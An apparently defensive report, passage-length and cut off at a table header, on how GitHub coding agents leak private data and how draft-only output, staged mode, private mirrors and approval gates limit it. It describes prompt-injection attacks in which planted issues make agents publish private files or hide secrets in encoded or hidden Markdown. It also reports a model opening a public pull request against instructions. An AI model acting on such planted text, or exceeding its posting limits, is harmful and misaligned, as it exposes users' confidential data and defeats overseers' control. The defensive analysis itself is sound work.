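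### Confirmed losses

Attackers may not have used any of these exact methods against a real organisation. Two months after Noma's disclosure, Cross (2026) wrote in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that there were still no confirmed reports of anyone exploiting GitLost. That is weak evidence of safety, since a victim might not notice or disclose a leak.

In February 2026, attackers used a closely related method to compromise a Cline workflow that ran Anthropic's agent, according to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, which relies on earlier press reports. They stole a token for publishing on npm, a registry programmers install software from, and used it to release a version of Cline's product that contained an unauthorised agent. The release was withdrawn after about eight hours.

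Isbarov and colleagues say that attack involved cache poisoning, in which an attacker plants files that later workflows reuse, so the token may never have appeared on a public page. The case confirms that prompt injection against coding agents has led to real theft, but not that the thieves collected the token from a comment or a pull request. The thieves published directly to npm, so merge review offered no protection at the last step.

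The 13,000 internal screenshots that Markovic reported are better evidence of loss through publication, because agents posted them to public repositories. Unwanted publication also doesn't require an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model in internal use opened a pull request in a public GitHub repository, despite instructions to post its results only on Slack. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work.

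### Was over-broad access the real fault?

Some commentators blamed the GitLost leak on the workflow's permissions. Expert Insights used the word "misconfigured" in its headline and attributed the leak to a workflow with excessive permissions and a guardrail that failed. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ saw the danger in connecting an agent to "too many repos, or overly broad tokens". On this view, a project that gives its agent the right access has little reason to worry about the timing of human review.

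The objection is right that a leak like GitLost is possible only after someone replaces the default token with a broader one. Noma widened the agent's access for its own test, and it is unknown how many organisations have done the same. Without that access, the agent could not have published the private README, however persuasive the issue was. Noma recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs, and Invariant Labs gives similar advice, including a limit of one repository per session.

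GitHub also provides a filter, described in its *Example*, that removes text by untrusted authors before the agent starts. If Noma's workflow had filtered the planted issue this way, the agent would not have read it. On a public project, however, the filter can also remove useful bug reports, many of which come from strangers.

But the objection supports controlling access rather than relying on merge review, because narrower permissions would have prevented GitLost and a more careful merge reviewer would not have.

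"Misconfigured" also describes some of the other cases poorly. Isbarov and colleagues ran four of their five workflows exactly as the vendors had published them, and those four account for four of the six successful leaks. A project that copies its vendor's example has hardly made a configuration error in the usual sense. An agent that calls a commercial language model also needs at least one credential, so a project can keep fewer secrets in its workflow but usually can't remove them all.

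Broad access can also be deliberate. Invariant Labs, which sells a more flexible alternative to ordinary token permissions, argues that those permissions are often too rigid and limit what an agent can do. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted by InfoQ, describes a private repository as an organisational boundary that held only while every reader of the code was a human employee. He advises treating everything an agent can read as something a single well-written issue could make public.

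The strength of the objection therefore depends on what the agent is for. If an agent only needs the public code, a token limited to that repository protects private data in other repositories better than any reviewer could, and with less effort. If the agent needs private data, the project also has to control what the agent publishes, and Noma's recommendations include limits on what agents can post in public. The maintainer in the invented example could restrict her agent to the invoice library. The customer's name would then be safe, but she would have to search the billing repository for the faulty invoice herself.

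## Does draft-only output stay out of public view?

If an agent needs private data, a project can still restrict it to draft-only output, where the agent prepares a change or a reply and a person reads it before deciding whether to publish it. This could have prevented most of the leaks described so far, but only if outsiders couldn't read the drafts.

Whether draft output on GitHub stays out of public view depends on the kind of draft. A draft pull request in a public repository is public, but comments in a pending review are visible only to their author. Work that an agent keeps on its vendor's servers stays out of public view until someone sends it to GitHub.

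### Draft pull requests

Draft status doesn't change who can read a pull request, so in a public repository anyone can read a draft's description, comments and commits as soon as it opens. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, nobody can merge a draft, and GitHub does not automatically ask code owners (the people responsible for particular files) to review it. GitHub recommends drafts for sharing unfinished work without formally requesting a review.

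A draft can even leave a leak exposed for longer, because strangers can read the draft as early as any other pull request, while reviewers may come to it later. GitHub asks code owners for a review only when someone marks the draft as ready, and some automated reviewers skip drafts as well. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, which documents how to run the coding agent Claude Code inside GitHub's automation service, lists drafts among the pull requests its review workflow ignores.

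According to GitHub, when a user creates a repository and enters a prompt describing what to build, Copilot cloud agent immediately opens a draft pull request and then pushes its changes there. If the new repository is public, each of those changes is public too.

### Pending reviews

A reviewer can write several comments on a pull request and submit them together. Until then, the comments are pending and "only visible to you", according to GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request*. The reviewer can edit them or abandon the whole review before anyone else sees them.

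Programs can also create pending reviews. According to GitHub, a review stays pending if the program that sends it leaves blank the field for approving the change, requesting changes or only commenting. *GitHub PR Draft (Pending) Review Comments*, by the programmer leighmcculloch, contains instructions for an agent to leave its findings this way, so that the user can check them and submit the review by hand.

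That method works when the agent uses the person's own account, because GitHub then treats the person as the author and shows them the comments. If the agent has a bot account, the bot is the author. GitHub does not appear to document who else can see a bot's pending review. If only the author can see it, as with ordinary pending reviews, the project's maintainers would need a separate program to fetch the comments with the bot's credentials and display them.

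Pending reviews protect better against mistakes than against attacks. An agent that can create a pending review can also submit one, so an attacker could plant an instruction to fill in the blank field and publish the review at once. Pending reviews also cover only comments on pull requests, so an agent that fixes bugs or answers issues has to publish its commits and replies in some other way.

### What each product makes public first

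The table below shows what becomes public first when five coding agents work on a public repository. It draws on documentation from GitHub and Anthropic, OpenAI's *Codex web*, and Google's *Reviewing code changes*. The Cursor row is based on weaker evidence, a thread in the company's user forum titled *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*.

| Agent and how it starts | First public output | Whose action publishes it |
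|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent, from the Agents tab on GitHub | Commits on a new branch | The agent's |
| Copilot cloud agent, from an assigned issue or a connected app such as Slack | A branch, then a pull request | The agent's |
| Claude Code's GitHub Action, from a mention in a comment | A comment that the agent updates as it works | The agent's |
| Claude Code's GitHub Action, from a prompt stored in the workflow | The workflow log | GitHub's automation service, during the run |
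| OpenAI Codex, from its web app | A branch and pull request | The user's, after Codex returns a diff |
| OpenAI Codex, from a comment on GitHub | A review, or a commit on the pull request's branch | The agent's |
| Google Jules | A branch or a pull request | The user's, with a publish button |
| Cursor, from an automation | A pull request | The agent's |

Jules and the Codex web app come closest to draft-only output. Jules shows its changes in Google's interface and sends them to GitHub when the user clicks "Publish branch" or "Publish PR". According to Google, users have been able to publish unfinished work at any point during a task since August 2025. Users can click either button without reading the diff. They might choose the branch as the more cautious option, but in a public repository both buttons make the code public.

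What Codex publishes depends on how the user starts it. In the web app, it works in OpenAI's cloud environment and the user sees the result first. On GitHub, it posts its reviews directly to the pull request. If someone asks for a fix in a comment, Codex starts a cloud task and can push the fix to the branch if it has permission, according to OpenAI. A project that relies on the private workspace would therefore have to block the use of Codex through GitHub.

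When someone mentions Claude Code's GitHub Action in an issue, the agent replies with a comment that it keeps updating. GitHub saves earlier versions of comments, so private data in an early version could remain readable after the agent has replaced it. When the agent changes code, by default it pushes a new branch and gives the user a link for opening the pull request. The code is therefore public before the user decides whether to open one.

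In the Cursor thread, a user wanted one automation to approve low-risk pull requests created by other automations. Someone replied that all Cursor automations shared one bot account, and that GitHub does not let an account approve its own pull requests. The user was considering a second account to get around this. People who find one approval tiresome for small changes may not welcome a second approval before publication.

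### When does Copilot open a pull request?

Some Copilot cloud agent sessions open a pull request automatically. According to GitHub, sessions that start on its website normally leave the code on a branch until the user asks for a pull request, but the integrations with Azure Boards, Jira, Linear, Slack and Teams can only open one directly. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, a training unit for programmers, is therefore correct only about some sessions when it states that the agent "doesn't automatically create or merge a pull request".

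On GitHub's website, Copilot also opens a pull request directly when a user assigns it an issue or gives it a task with the "/task" command in Copilot Chat. It does the same when a user hands over work from Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor.

Handing a task to the agent from Visual Studio Code can also publish the user's own work. According to Microsoft, one of the editor's tools automatically pushes the user's pending changes to a remote branch before the agent starts. If the repository is public and those changes include a password the user meant to remove, the push makes the password public.

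Waiting to open the pull request means fewer people are likely to see the code early, because GitHub emails a project's watchers about new pull requests but not about new branches. The code is still public, though. In the invented example of the leaked invoice, the competitor learned of the discount from such an email. If the colleague had read the diff on the branch before the pull request was opened, the competitor might never have seen the discount. But a program following GitHub's public events feed could still have found the commit within minutes.

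According to GitHub, Copilot can also write a plan for the user to approve before it changes any code. This lets the user intervene before anything becomes public, but they can review only what the agent intends to do. A plan to "add a test for months with 31 days" would have looked harmless to the maintainer in the example, because it wouldn't have mentioned the invoice.

If a user assigns Copilot an issue from a private repository and chooses a public repository for the work, GitHub displays a warning before the session starts. The user can then stop the issue's title, description and existing comments from reaching an agent that writes in public. The warning doesn't cover private data that the agent finds later.

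In its guidance on responsible use, GitHub acknowledges that the agent could expose sensitive information and tells users to review all of the agent's outputs thoroughly "prior to merging". In a public repository, that review comes too late to prevent a leak, because anyone can already see the draft pull request.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows publishes an agent's work

GitHub Agentic Workflows separates the agent from publishing more strictly than most of these products do. The agent can only propose a write, which the system stores and checks before a separate job carries it out. The invoice in the invented example would go through this process as follows.

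1. **The agent reads.** It has no permission to write to GitHub. It runs in an isolated container behind a firewall, and the key for its language model is in a separate program that it cannot reach, according to GitHub. The maintainer has given the workflow a token for the billing repository, so the agent finds the invoice there.
2. **The agent proposes a write.** It calls a tool that stores a request to open a pull request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that the tool returns an identifier for the queued operation, since no pull request exists yet. The invoice is now part of a staged write.
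3. **Fixed rules filter the request.** They check that the workflow's author has allowed this kind of write and that the agent has not exceeded its quota, which by default is one new pull request per run. They also moderate the content and remove patterns such as unwanted links and recognisable secrets. The invoice contains nothing they look for.
4. **A language model checks for threats.** By default, the same AI engine that runs the agent examines the proposed text, the code changes and the purpose of the workflow. It reports whether it has found prompt injection, leaked secrets or malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. Any positive answer blocks the write, and so does a failure of the check itself. GitHub describes leaked secrets as exposed keys, tokens, passwords and credentials, so the customer's 18 per cent discount would probably pass.
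5. **A separate job publishes.** This job has permission to write and opens the pull request, which makes the invoice public.

By default, none of these steps requires a person to look at the content. GitHub states that configured outputs "may publish content, update metadata or merge pull requests automatically", and that any requirement for review depends on the configuration. If the author leaves out the section on outputs, the agent can still open one issue per run unless a setting explicitly prevents it.

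An author can automate approvals that GitHub otherwise leaves to people. One optional output approves a workflow run that GitHub is holding, and an experimental one merges pull requests after certain checks. A project can also add a human step between the threat check and the publishing job.

The process protects against some kinds of harm. An agent following a planted instruction can't flood a project with comments, because the publishing job enforces a limit, and it can't post with a stolen write token if its container never held one. But one permitted comment may be enough to leak private data. In GitLost, researchers extracted a private README through a workflow of this kind.

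The maintainer could add checks of her own. GitHub lets a workflow run extra programs on the stored text and code changes before publication, or give the language model further instructions. A short script that searched for every name on the company's customer list would have caught this invoice. It would miss a phrase such as "our largest client in Leeds", and the maintainer would have to give the script the list without publishing it. The language model might recognise such a phrase, but GitHub's description of the check gives no figures for how often it catches a leak.

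Blocking a write may also leave the text readable. GitHub's diagram shows the agent's output passing to the threat check as artifacts, which anyone signed in to GitHub can download from a public repository. Unless GitHub protects these files in a way its description omits, an outsider could read the invoice there even if the check blocks the pull request. Few people would think to look, and GitHub wouldn't email anyone about the files, but an attacker who had planted the instruction would have good reason to look.

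### Scanning for secrets before publication

GitHub's MCP server also scans for secrets before publication. An agent connected to GitHub through the remote version of this server sends each action, such as posting a comment, as a tool call. According to GitHub, the server scans every call that involves a public repository and blocks it by default if it finds a secret. The user normally gets a link to bypass the block.

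Blocking credentials at the server is much better than scanning for them after the push. Outside scanners may find a published key in about five minutes, but they never find one that the server has blocked. Copilot cloud agent's own scan can run after the first push to the branch, so fixing the code then may leave the key in an earlier commit.

GitHub acknowledges that the server's scan "won't stop non-secret data leaks". The scan also doesn't cover writes that bypass the server, such as commits an agent pushes with ordinary command-line tools. In its description of Agentic Workflows' security, GitHub warns that an agent under an attacker's influence can encode secrets in issues, pull requests and comments. A scanner that recognises a key by its usual format could miss an encoded copy.

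These scans make sense even for a project that uses draft-only output, because a person can easily overlook a key in a long diff.

### Can outsiders read a staged preview?

Staged mode in GitHub Agentic Workflows comes closer to draft-only output. The agent works as usual, but the system skips every write and shows a preview instead. According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the preview appears in the run's summary and includes every field the agent filled in. For a pull request, this means the title, description, branch name and full diff.

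GitHub does not specify who can read the preview. It appears in the workflow run's summary, so anyone who can read the run's logs can very likely read it too. A project should therefore assume that running staged mode in a public repository publishes the agent's proposed text, although on a page few outsiders visit.

In the example, staged mode would have prevented the pull request and the email to the competitor. The customer's name and discount would still have appeared in the run's summary, along with the rest of the invoice.

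GitHub designed staged mode for testing a workflow. It recommends that authors trigger the workflow on a real event, read the preview, adjust the instructions and repeat until the output looks right, then switch staged mode off. The procedure has no step for approving a preview and publishing exactly that text. The next run generates new output, which may differ from the previews because language models do not always respond in the same way. Reading previews therefore gives a reviewer some information about the workflow, but does not let them check the public output before it appears.

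Workflow authors can also stage some kinds of output and leave others live. For example, a workflow can preview its pull requests while posting its comments as normal. This is convenient for testing one new feature, but private data can still leak through the comments.

If a workflow has a custom publishing job, its author has to write code that checks whether staged mode is on, using a variable that GitHub sets. Without that check, the job could send a real message during a run meant as a test.

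### What draft-only output costs

The largest drawback of draft-only output is that the agent can't reply to contributors directly. Someone who reports a bug at night may otherwise get a useful question from an agent within minutes, but with draft-only output the question waits for a maintainer, and so does any follow-up. The project also loses the main benefit of agents that respond to mentions, since people mention them to get a public reply.

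The agent may also lose feedback from continuous integration, the automated builds and tests that many projects run on every proposed change. These normally run on code pushed to GitHub, so they can't test code that stays in Jules or the Codex web app. An agent can run many of the tests in its own environment, but it may not have every operating system or outside service that the project uses.

This loss is smaller for Copilot, because by default GitHub doesn't run automated workflows on Copilot's changes until a person approves them. Anthropic also warns that GitHub doesn't start workflows for commits made with the default token. Some projects would therefore lose less, because their agents already don't receive this feedback automatically.

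Publishing the finished work takes an extra step, which varies by product. In Jules, the user clicks a button. To publish a preview from staged mode or a report from a workflow log, a maintainer has to copy the text into a comment or apply the code change by hand. GitHub Agentic Workflows normally adds a footer to what it publishes, stating that a workflow generated it. Copied text may lose this footer and appear under the maintainer's name.

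Draft-only output has few drawbacks when the reader is the maintainer. Anthropic's documentation includes a workflow that summarises the previous day's commits and open issues at 09:00 UTC each day. The agent gets one tool for listing commits and one for listing issues, and its report goes to the workflow log, so it doesn't need to post anything. In a public repository, outsiders can read the log, but they can already read the commits and issues summarised there.

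A report that draws on private data needs a private destination. Copilot can research a repository and answer a maintainer's questions in a session, which is private by default. GitHub Agentic Workflows can create an issue in the work-tracking services Jira or Linear instead of on GitHub. The final report can then stay private, but if the workflow runs in a public repository, its logs and artifacts may still expose the same text.

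Draft-only output therefore works well when the agent is doing research for a maintainer. In the example, the maintainer could ask the agent in a private session which invoices show the wrong due date. This would still save her the time of searching the billing code, but she would have to publish the fix and write the public test herself, using a made-up customer.

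## Can the agent work in a private mirror until its output is approved?

A private mirror is a private copy of a public repository where an agent or a person can work before the project publishes selected results. An agent in a mirror can still push code, get test results and discuss a pull request with maintainers. It would lose much of this if it could only produce drafts. A mirror can keep private data from leaking through code if the reviewer notices the data and the publishing step excludes it. It offers much less protection for replies to outside contributors, because those have to appear in the public repository.

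### From the private copy to the public project

A project could set up a mirror for a coding agent as follows.

1. A maintainer downloads the public repository with its full history and uploads it to a new private repository.
2. The maintainer gives the agent a token that can write to the mirror but not to the public repository.
3. The agent pushes a branch to the mirror, opens a pull request there and responds to comments.
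4. A person checks whether the change works and whether outsiders may read all of it.
5. A separate job copies the approved commits to a public branch and opens a pull request. The job has its own credential, which the agent can't read.
6. The public project reviews and merges the change in the usual way.

The decision in step 4 is publication approval, because nothing the agent has written is public yet. If the reviewer rejects the change, it stays in the mirror. An attacker can still plant an instruction in a public issue and get the agent to copy private data into a pull request, but the attacker can't read that pull request.

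Some companies already handle their human programmers' work this way. Eclipse S-CORE's *Enterprise Forking Guide for S-CORE Repositories*, written for companies that contribute to an open-source vehicle software project, describes an "internal-first" workflow. A developer opens an internal pull request from an unverified branch to a verified one. Colleagues review it, and automated checks look for secrets. The company transfers the change to its public fork and proposes it to the project only after these steps.

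For the transfer, the Eclipse S-CORE guide gives a sample job that signs in as a GitHub App, a kind of program account with its own permissions. The guide recommends this over a personal access token, which takes more work to manage and can expose a long-lived credential.

### Why a fork is not private

A fork of a public repository is always public, so GitHub's fork button can't create a private mirror of one. According to GitHub's *Forks*, the owner can't change a fork's visibility separately. The original, its forks and the forks of those forks make up a repository network with one visibility setting. They also share Git data, which is one reason deleted commits can stay reachable.

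A maintainer could instead make the whole repository private while the agent works, but this would cause more trouble than it prevents. Existing public forks would stay public in a separate network, and people without access couldn't report bugs in the meantime. The agent's branches would also become public as soon as the maintainer made the repository public again.

Uploading the history to a new private repository avoids these problems because the new repository isn't part of the public network. But GitHub has no built-in way to keep the two repositories in sync or carry changes back to the public one. GitHub said it built a separate tool for this reason, explaining that the fork network made it impossible to use the site's own features to review a contribution privately before opening a public pull request.

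### GitHub's Private Mirrors App

That tool is the Private Mirrors App, an open-source program that GitHub (2024) released as a public beta. It creates private mirrors, synchronises them and deletes them when the work is done. GitHub built it for organisations whose rules or regulators require code review before publication. Its README lists leaks of credentials, intellectual property and personal or health information among the concerns that stop companies contributing to open-source projects.

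The app places a public fork between the mirror and the original project. Developers open pull requests in the mirror, where the organisation can require approval from particular teams. The app then copies the approved work to the public fork, and the developer opens an ordinary pull request from there, according to GitHub.

The work becomes public when it reaches the fork, before the original project reviews it. Approval in the mirror is therefore the last chance to stop a leak. Reviewers need to know this, since merging a change in a private repository doesn't normally publish it.

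An organisation has to run its own instance of the app, and GitHub's support contracts don't cover it. The README still describes the app as a beta that has not reached version 1.0.

### Copybara

Google uses a program called Copybara to move code between its internal repositories and public ones. Its README (Bazel Central Registry, *copybara*, 2025) lists keeping a confidential repository and a public one in sync as a common use. A project has to choose one repository as authoritative, but people can contribute to either.

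Copybara can leave out files, replace text and rename folders as it copies code, so a company can keep an internal address or a proprietary module out of the public copy. It can also combine many commits into one or publish them individually.

Such a filter removes only what someone thought to list. Eclipse S-CORE's sample configuration copies every file except four, all of which control the copying itself. If an agent put a customer's invoice among the tests, this configuration would publish it. A project could instead list the folders that Copybara may copy, but that list would normally include the tests, because outside contributors need them.

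### Security embargoes

Open-source projects hid unfinished work long before coding agents existed. When someone reports a security flaw, the maintainers often agree to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret until a fix is ready. A public commit that repairs the flaw would show attackers where it is while most users are still running the vulnerable version.

The Meltdown processor flaw is a well-known case of early exposure. In late 2017, Linux developers were adding a defence in public while the flaw was still secret. On 26 December, an engineer at the chip maker AMD posted a patch that switched the defence off for AMD's processors. The engineer explained in the patch message that those processors didn't allow a certain kind of speculative memory access, which pointed readers towards the flaw. The companies involved had planned to announce Meltdown on 9 January 2018 but did so on 3 January,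 after press reports and growing speculation. The patches had to be public for Linux users to get them, but the engineer could have left out the explanation until the flaw was announced.

GitHub supports embargoes with temporary private forks, an exception to its rule that forks of public repositories are public. A maintainer drafts a security advisory, a notice describing the flaw, then creates the fork from it. Only people with access to the advisory can open the fork. According to GitHub's *Collaborating in a temporary private fork to resolve a repository security vulnerability*, an administrator merges all the fork's open pull requests at once and can then publish the advisory.

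GitHub gives up several ordinary safeguards to protect the secret. Outside integrations, including those that run automated tests, can't access the fork, and the usual checks on pull requests don't run. When the administrator merges the fix, GitHub doesn't enforce the target branch's protection rules, including any required approval. A coding agent that connects to GitHub as an integration probably can't use the fork either, though a maintainer could run an agent on their own computer.

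A temporary private fork could give an attacker access to what an agent writes. Canonical's *How to apply security patches without the risk of exposing vulnerabilities* explains that when a maintainer accepts a privately reported flaw, GitHub automatically adds the reporter as a collaborator on the advisory. Collaborators can read the fork. An attacker could therefore report an invented flaw, include an instruction for the agent, and read the private data when the agent writes it to the fork.

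Embargoes show that programmers can work in private and publish later, but an embargoed fix is easier to handle than an agent's pull request. Everyone working on the fix knows that it is secret, and it stops being secret when it is released. In an agent's pull request, the secret may be one line in a change that is otherwise fit to publish, and the reviewer has to find it. The customer's discount in the invented example also has no set date when it can be made public.

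The table below compares what the three tools keep private and what they publish.

| Tool | What stays private | What the tool publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Private Mirrors App | Pull requests and discussion in the mirror | Approved commits with their history, authors and signatures, unless someone combines them first |
| Temporary private fork | The fix, until an administrator merges it | The changes in all open pull requests, at once |
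| Copybara | Files and text that the configuration removes | Everything else, as one commit or as a series |

### Leaks that a mirror lets through

The easiest mistake is to publish the commit history along with the approved output. Suppose an agent adds an invoice in one commit, and a reviewer notices and has the agent delete it in the next. The pull request's final diff no longer shows the invoice, but the first commit still contains it. The Private Mirrors App doesn't rewrite commits, so if the reviewer merges the two commits as they are, the app can publish both.

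GitHub recommends a squash merge here, which combines the commits into one that contains only the final result. The new commit's message also needs checking, because when someone squashes several commits, GitHub by default suggests a message that includes the original commit messages. If one of those was "Replace Harcourt's invoice with a made-up one", the suggested message would still name the customer.

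Projects that want to keep separate commits can clean each one instead. The software company Hyland has described using a Git command that deletes private code from every commit in a branch's history before publication. This works well for a known folder of private code, but someone still has to notice a stray invoice before the command can remove it.

A mirror also fails if the agent has a credential that can write to the public repository. The setup commands in Worklytics' *Create a private fork*, a guide for people who adapt the company's software privately, replace the public repository's upload address with "DISABLE" to prevent accidental pushes from that copy. But this is a local setting, so an agent with the right credential could change it back or push to the public repository's full address. An agent running on a maintainer's computer may have such a credential because the maintainer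 is signed in.

The publishing job's credential needs the same care. In Eclipse S-CORE's example, the files that control publication are in the internal repository, next to the code. If the agent could change those files without review, it might alter what the job copies or get the job to reveal its credential. Keeping the files in a repository the agent can't write to would be safer.

Comments are harder to move out of the mirror than code, because Git can copy commits between repositories but not replies to a stranger's bug report. The agent can write its reply in the mirror, but a person or a program then has to post it on the public issue. If the project lets the agent post replies directly, the agent needs public write access again, and the attacks on Noma's workflow and Guan's three targets leaked data through such comments.

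Finally, the reviewer may check only whether the code is correct. A private repository makes this more likely, because a customer's name looks normal there but might look out of place in a public pull request. The project can reduce this risk by asking the reviewer to approve the exact text and files that will become public, rather than the internal pull request. Copybara makes this practical because developers can run it locally to preview what it will transfer, according to Eclipse S-CORE.

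The documentation for these tools describes human contributors. It includes no figures on coding agents or on how often internal review catches confidential material.

### What a mirror costs

Someone has to bring each public change into the mirror, and the work grows as the two versions diverge. GitHub maintains its own modified version of Git, and its *Being friendly* (2022) describes merges as tricky when that version has moved far from the original, or when one large change in the original affects many of GitHub's additions. An agent's mirror should diverge less, because the agent's changes are supposed to return to the public project. But an agent can open many pull requests in a day, and each one that waits for approval may conflict with what others have merged in the meantime.

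Projects also run many tests twice, once in the mirror before approval and again on the public pull request. GitHub runs its standard automation free for public repositories but limits free use for private ones. Publishing every commit separately can add to the load. In *Recommended process for adding new workflows?*, a Copybara user worried that sending a project's 1,900 commits in quick succession would use up build resources that developers needed.

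Copying a repository's code and history doesn't copy its issues or discussions, so the agent can't see the bug report unless someone passes it on. References between the two repositories can also break. In *Looking for ideas*, a programmer who wanted to move five years of commits to another repository found that the links in those commits led to the wrong pull requests. GitHub had matched each number to the pull request with that number in the new repository. An agent's "fixes #12" could likewise point to an unrelated public issue, and GitHub might close that issue when someone merges the commit.

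If the agent works in a private mirror, outside contributors see less of its work and wait longer for it. They may spend time fixing a bug without knowing that the agent is already fixing it. Eclipse S-CORE expects internal-first work to take longer to merge and warns that it may hinder collaboration.

Contributors face a further complication if the private repository is authoritative. OpenXLA's *Copybara quirks* describes this setup for XLA, a machine learning compiler whose main copy is inside Google. Google imports an outsider's pull request, tests it internally and publishes the result as a separate commit under the contributor's name. Copybara then closes the original pull request without marking it as merged, so a successful contribution can look like a rejected one. The published code may also differ slightly from what the contributor wrote. A project that adopts a mirror only for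 its agent can avoid this by keeping the public repository authoritative.

Eclipse S-CORE also describes a mixed approach, with small changes made in public and large or sensitive ones made internally. This would reduce the overhead, but size is a poor guide to what an agent might leak. The small fix for 31-day months, for example, contained a customer's name and discount.

### The invented example in a mirror

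Suppose the maintainer of the invoice library had set up a private mirror before the bug report arrived. Her agent's token can read the billing repository and write to the mirror, but it can't write to the public library. A small program copies each new public issue into the mirror.

At 18:04 on Tuesday, the agent pushes the same branch to the private mirror, with the customer's invoice as a test. At 18:05 it opens a pull request that mentions the 18 per cent discount. GitHub emails only the people who watch the mirror, all of whom work for the company. The competitor who read the description at 20:31 in the original example gets no email, and the push doesn't appear in GitHub's public events feed.

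The colleague opens the pull request at 09:10 on Wednesday, notices the customer's name and asks the agent to invent a customer instead. The agent replaces the invoice in a second commit. The colleague squashes the two commits, writes a new commit message and approves the result for publication. At 09:40 the publishing job opens a pull request on the public library with the fix and a harmless test, and the invoice never becomes public.

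If the colleague had approved both commits without squashing them, the customer's name and discount would have become public at 09:40, in a commit that the final diff doesn't show. The same would have happened if she had checked only that the test passed.

The mirror also leaves the user who reported the bug without an answer overnight. To help that user, the maintainer could let the agent reply on the public issue as soon as it finds the cause. At 18:06 it might explain that the fault also affects an invoice with an 18 per cent discount for a named customer. The code would stay safe in the mirror, but the competitor would still learn about the discount by email.

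## What does approval before every post cost, and does it catch leaks?

A private mirror protects an agent's code better than its replies to outside contributors. A project can cover both by requiring a person to read and approve every branch, pull request and comment before it becomes public.

In principle, requiring approval before every post prevents every leak that the reviewer recognises. Tests of similar approval tasks suggest that people would miss many leaks, especially after a long run of harmless requests. Approval also takes reviewers' time and delays the project, and the delay is usually the greater burden.

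### Confirmation prompts in the agent's client

The simplest place for the decision is the client, the program the user runs the agent in. Before the agent calls a tool, the client shows a confirmation prompt and waits for the user to allow or refuse the call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes these prompts appearing before Claude Code runs a command or changes a file. They were the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing them with an automated check for new sessions on several of its plans.

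A confirmation prompt works only if someone is there to answer it. Anthropic says Claude Code cannot prompt for confirmation when it runs without a user interface. The workflows that Guan and Noma attacked ran inside GitHub's automation service, where nobody would have been there to answer a prompt.

The approval prompt may also show too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent security, found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. In the invented example, the maintainer would have seen a command to push a branch named after the 31-day bug. She would have had no reason to refuse, because the command doesn't contain the customer's invoice.

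A command can also hide a public write completely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of incidents in which agents damaged users' files, gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. If the user's computer is signed in to GitHub, that code could push to a public repository.

### A publishing job that waits for a reviewer

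GitHub Actions offers a stronger version, in which a workflow author can attach a job to an environment (a named set of secrets and protection rules) and require a person's approval before the job starts. GitHub designed this for releasing software, but a project can also use it for an agent's posts.

1. The agent's job stores the proposed comment or code change and ends. It never holds a credential that can write to the public repository.
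2. A second job, attached to the protected environment, is ready to publish. GitHub holds it and notifies the reviewers.
3. A reviewer approves or rejects the job. After a rejection, the workflow fails and nothing goes out.
4. After an approval, the job starts, reads the publishing credential from the environment's secrets and posts the text.

GitHub's *Deployments and environments* states that an environment can list up to six users or teams as reviewers and one approval is enough. Reviewers need only read access to the repository, so a project could appoint someone from its legal or sales team who knows which customer details are confidential. GitHub says a job can't reach the environment's secrets until a reviewer approves it, so an agent that ignores its instructions can't publish with a credential stored there without approval, whereas a client's prompt protects only the calls it covers.

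According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, two environment settings can make the approval rule stricter. One stops people from approving runs they started themselves, and the other stops administrators from forcing a waiting job to proceed, which they can otherwise do.

GitHub's procedure has no step in which the reviewer reads what the job will publish. The reviewer opens the run, clicks "Review deployments", selects the environment and approves or rejects it. So the reviewer can read the text, the project has to display it somewhere, most obviously in the run's summary or a downloadable artifact. In a public repository, outsiders can download the artifact and can very likely read the summary, so either choice could publish the text before the reviewer decides.

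GitHub Agentic Workflows has the same problem because GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires staged writes to pass through artifact storage. Unless the project encrypts the artifact or GitHub restricts access to it, an attacker can download the text at any time during a three-hour wait for approval.

A project could avoid this by running the workflow in a private repository, such as the mirror, and letting only the last job write to the public one. But GitHub offers required reviewers in private repositories only on its Enterprise plan. Other projects would have to build their own approval step, for example in a private chat channel.

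A job waiting for approval can also block other work. Publica.la's *Deploy approval pattern*, an engineering note from a software company, describes a job that waited about 20 hours in April 2026 because nobody clicked the review button. GitHub lets jobs share a queue that runs one at a time, and a job waiting for approval takes up that slot. If all of an agent's comments go through one queue, a forgotten comment could hold up the rest.

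### What the reviewer has to see

A reviewer who sees only "post a comment on issue 12" can judge whether the agent should reply, but not whether the reply is safe to publish. To judge that, the reviewer needs the exact text, its destination and its audience. The reviewer has to be told the audience because a repository's name doesn't show who can read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that a push can be routine in a private repository but a leak in a public one.

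The reviewer should see the raw text as well as the formatted version. GitHub comments use Markdown, a simple markup language, and the page displays the result instead of the source. Formatting can hide content in several ways:

- An HTML comment in the source doesn't appear on the page, but a program that fetches the text receives it.
- A link displays its label, while the address behind it may contain a customer's name or a key.
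- A collapsible section hides its contents until someone opens it.

An agent following a planted instruction could pass private data to an attacker in a comment that looks harmless. Even the comment's raw text can contain invisible characters, so the approval screen should show their codes. The text can also contain an encoded key that a person reads without recognising, so a cautious reviewer would reject any long string whose purpose is unclear.

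For code, the exact text means every commit that will become public, including its message, and the branch name, not just the final diff.

A reviewer who sees the exact text of a post still doesn't see where the information came from. The reviewer of the invoice library might mistake "Harcourt, 18 per cent" for an invented test case unless the approval screen also shows that the agent copied it from the billing repository.

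Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such information helps. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

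The study divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on actions that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
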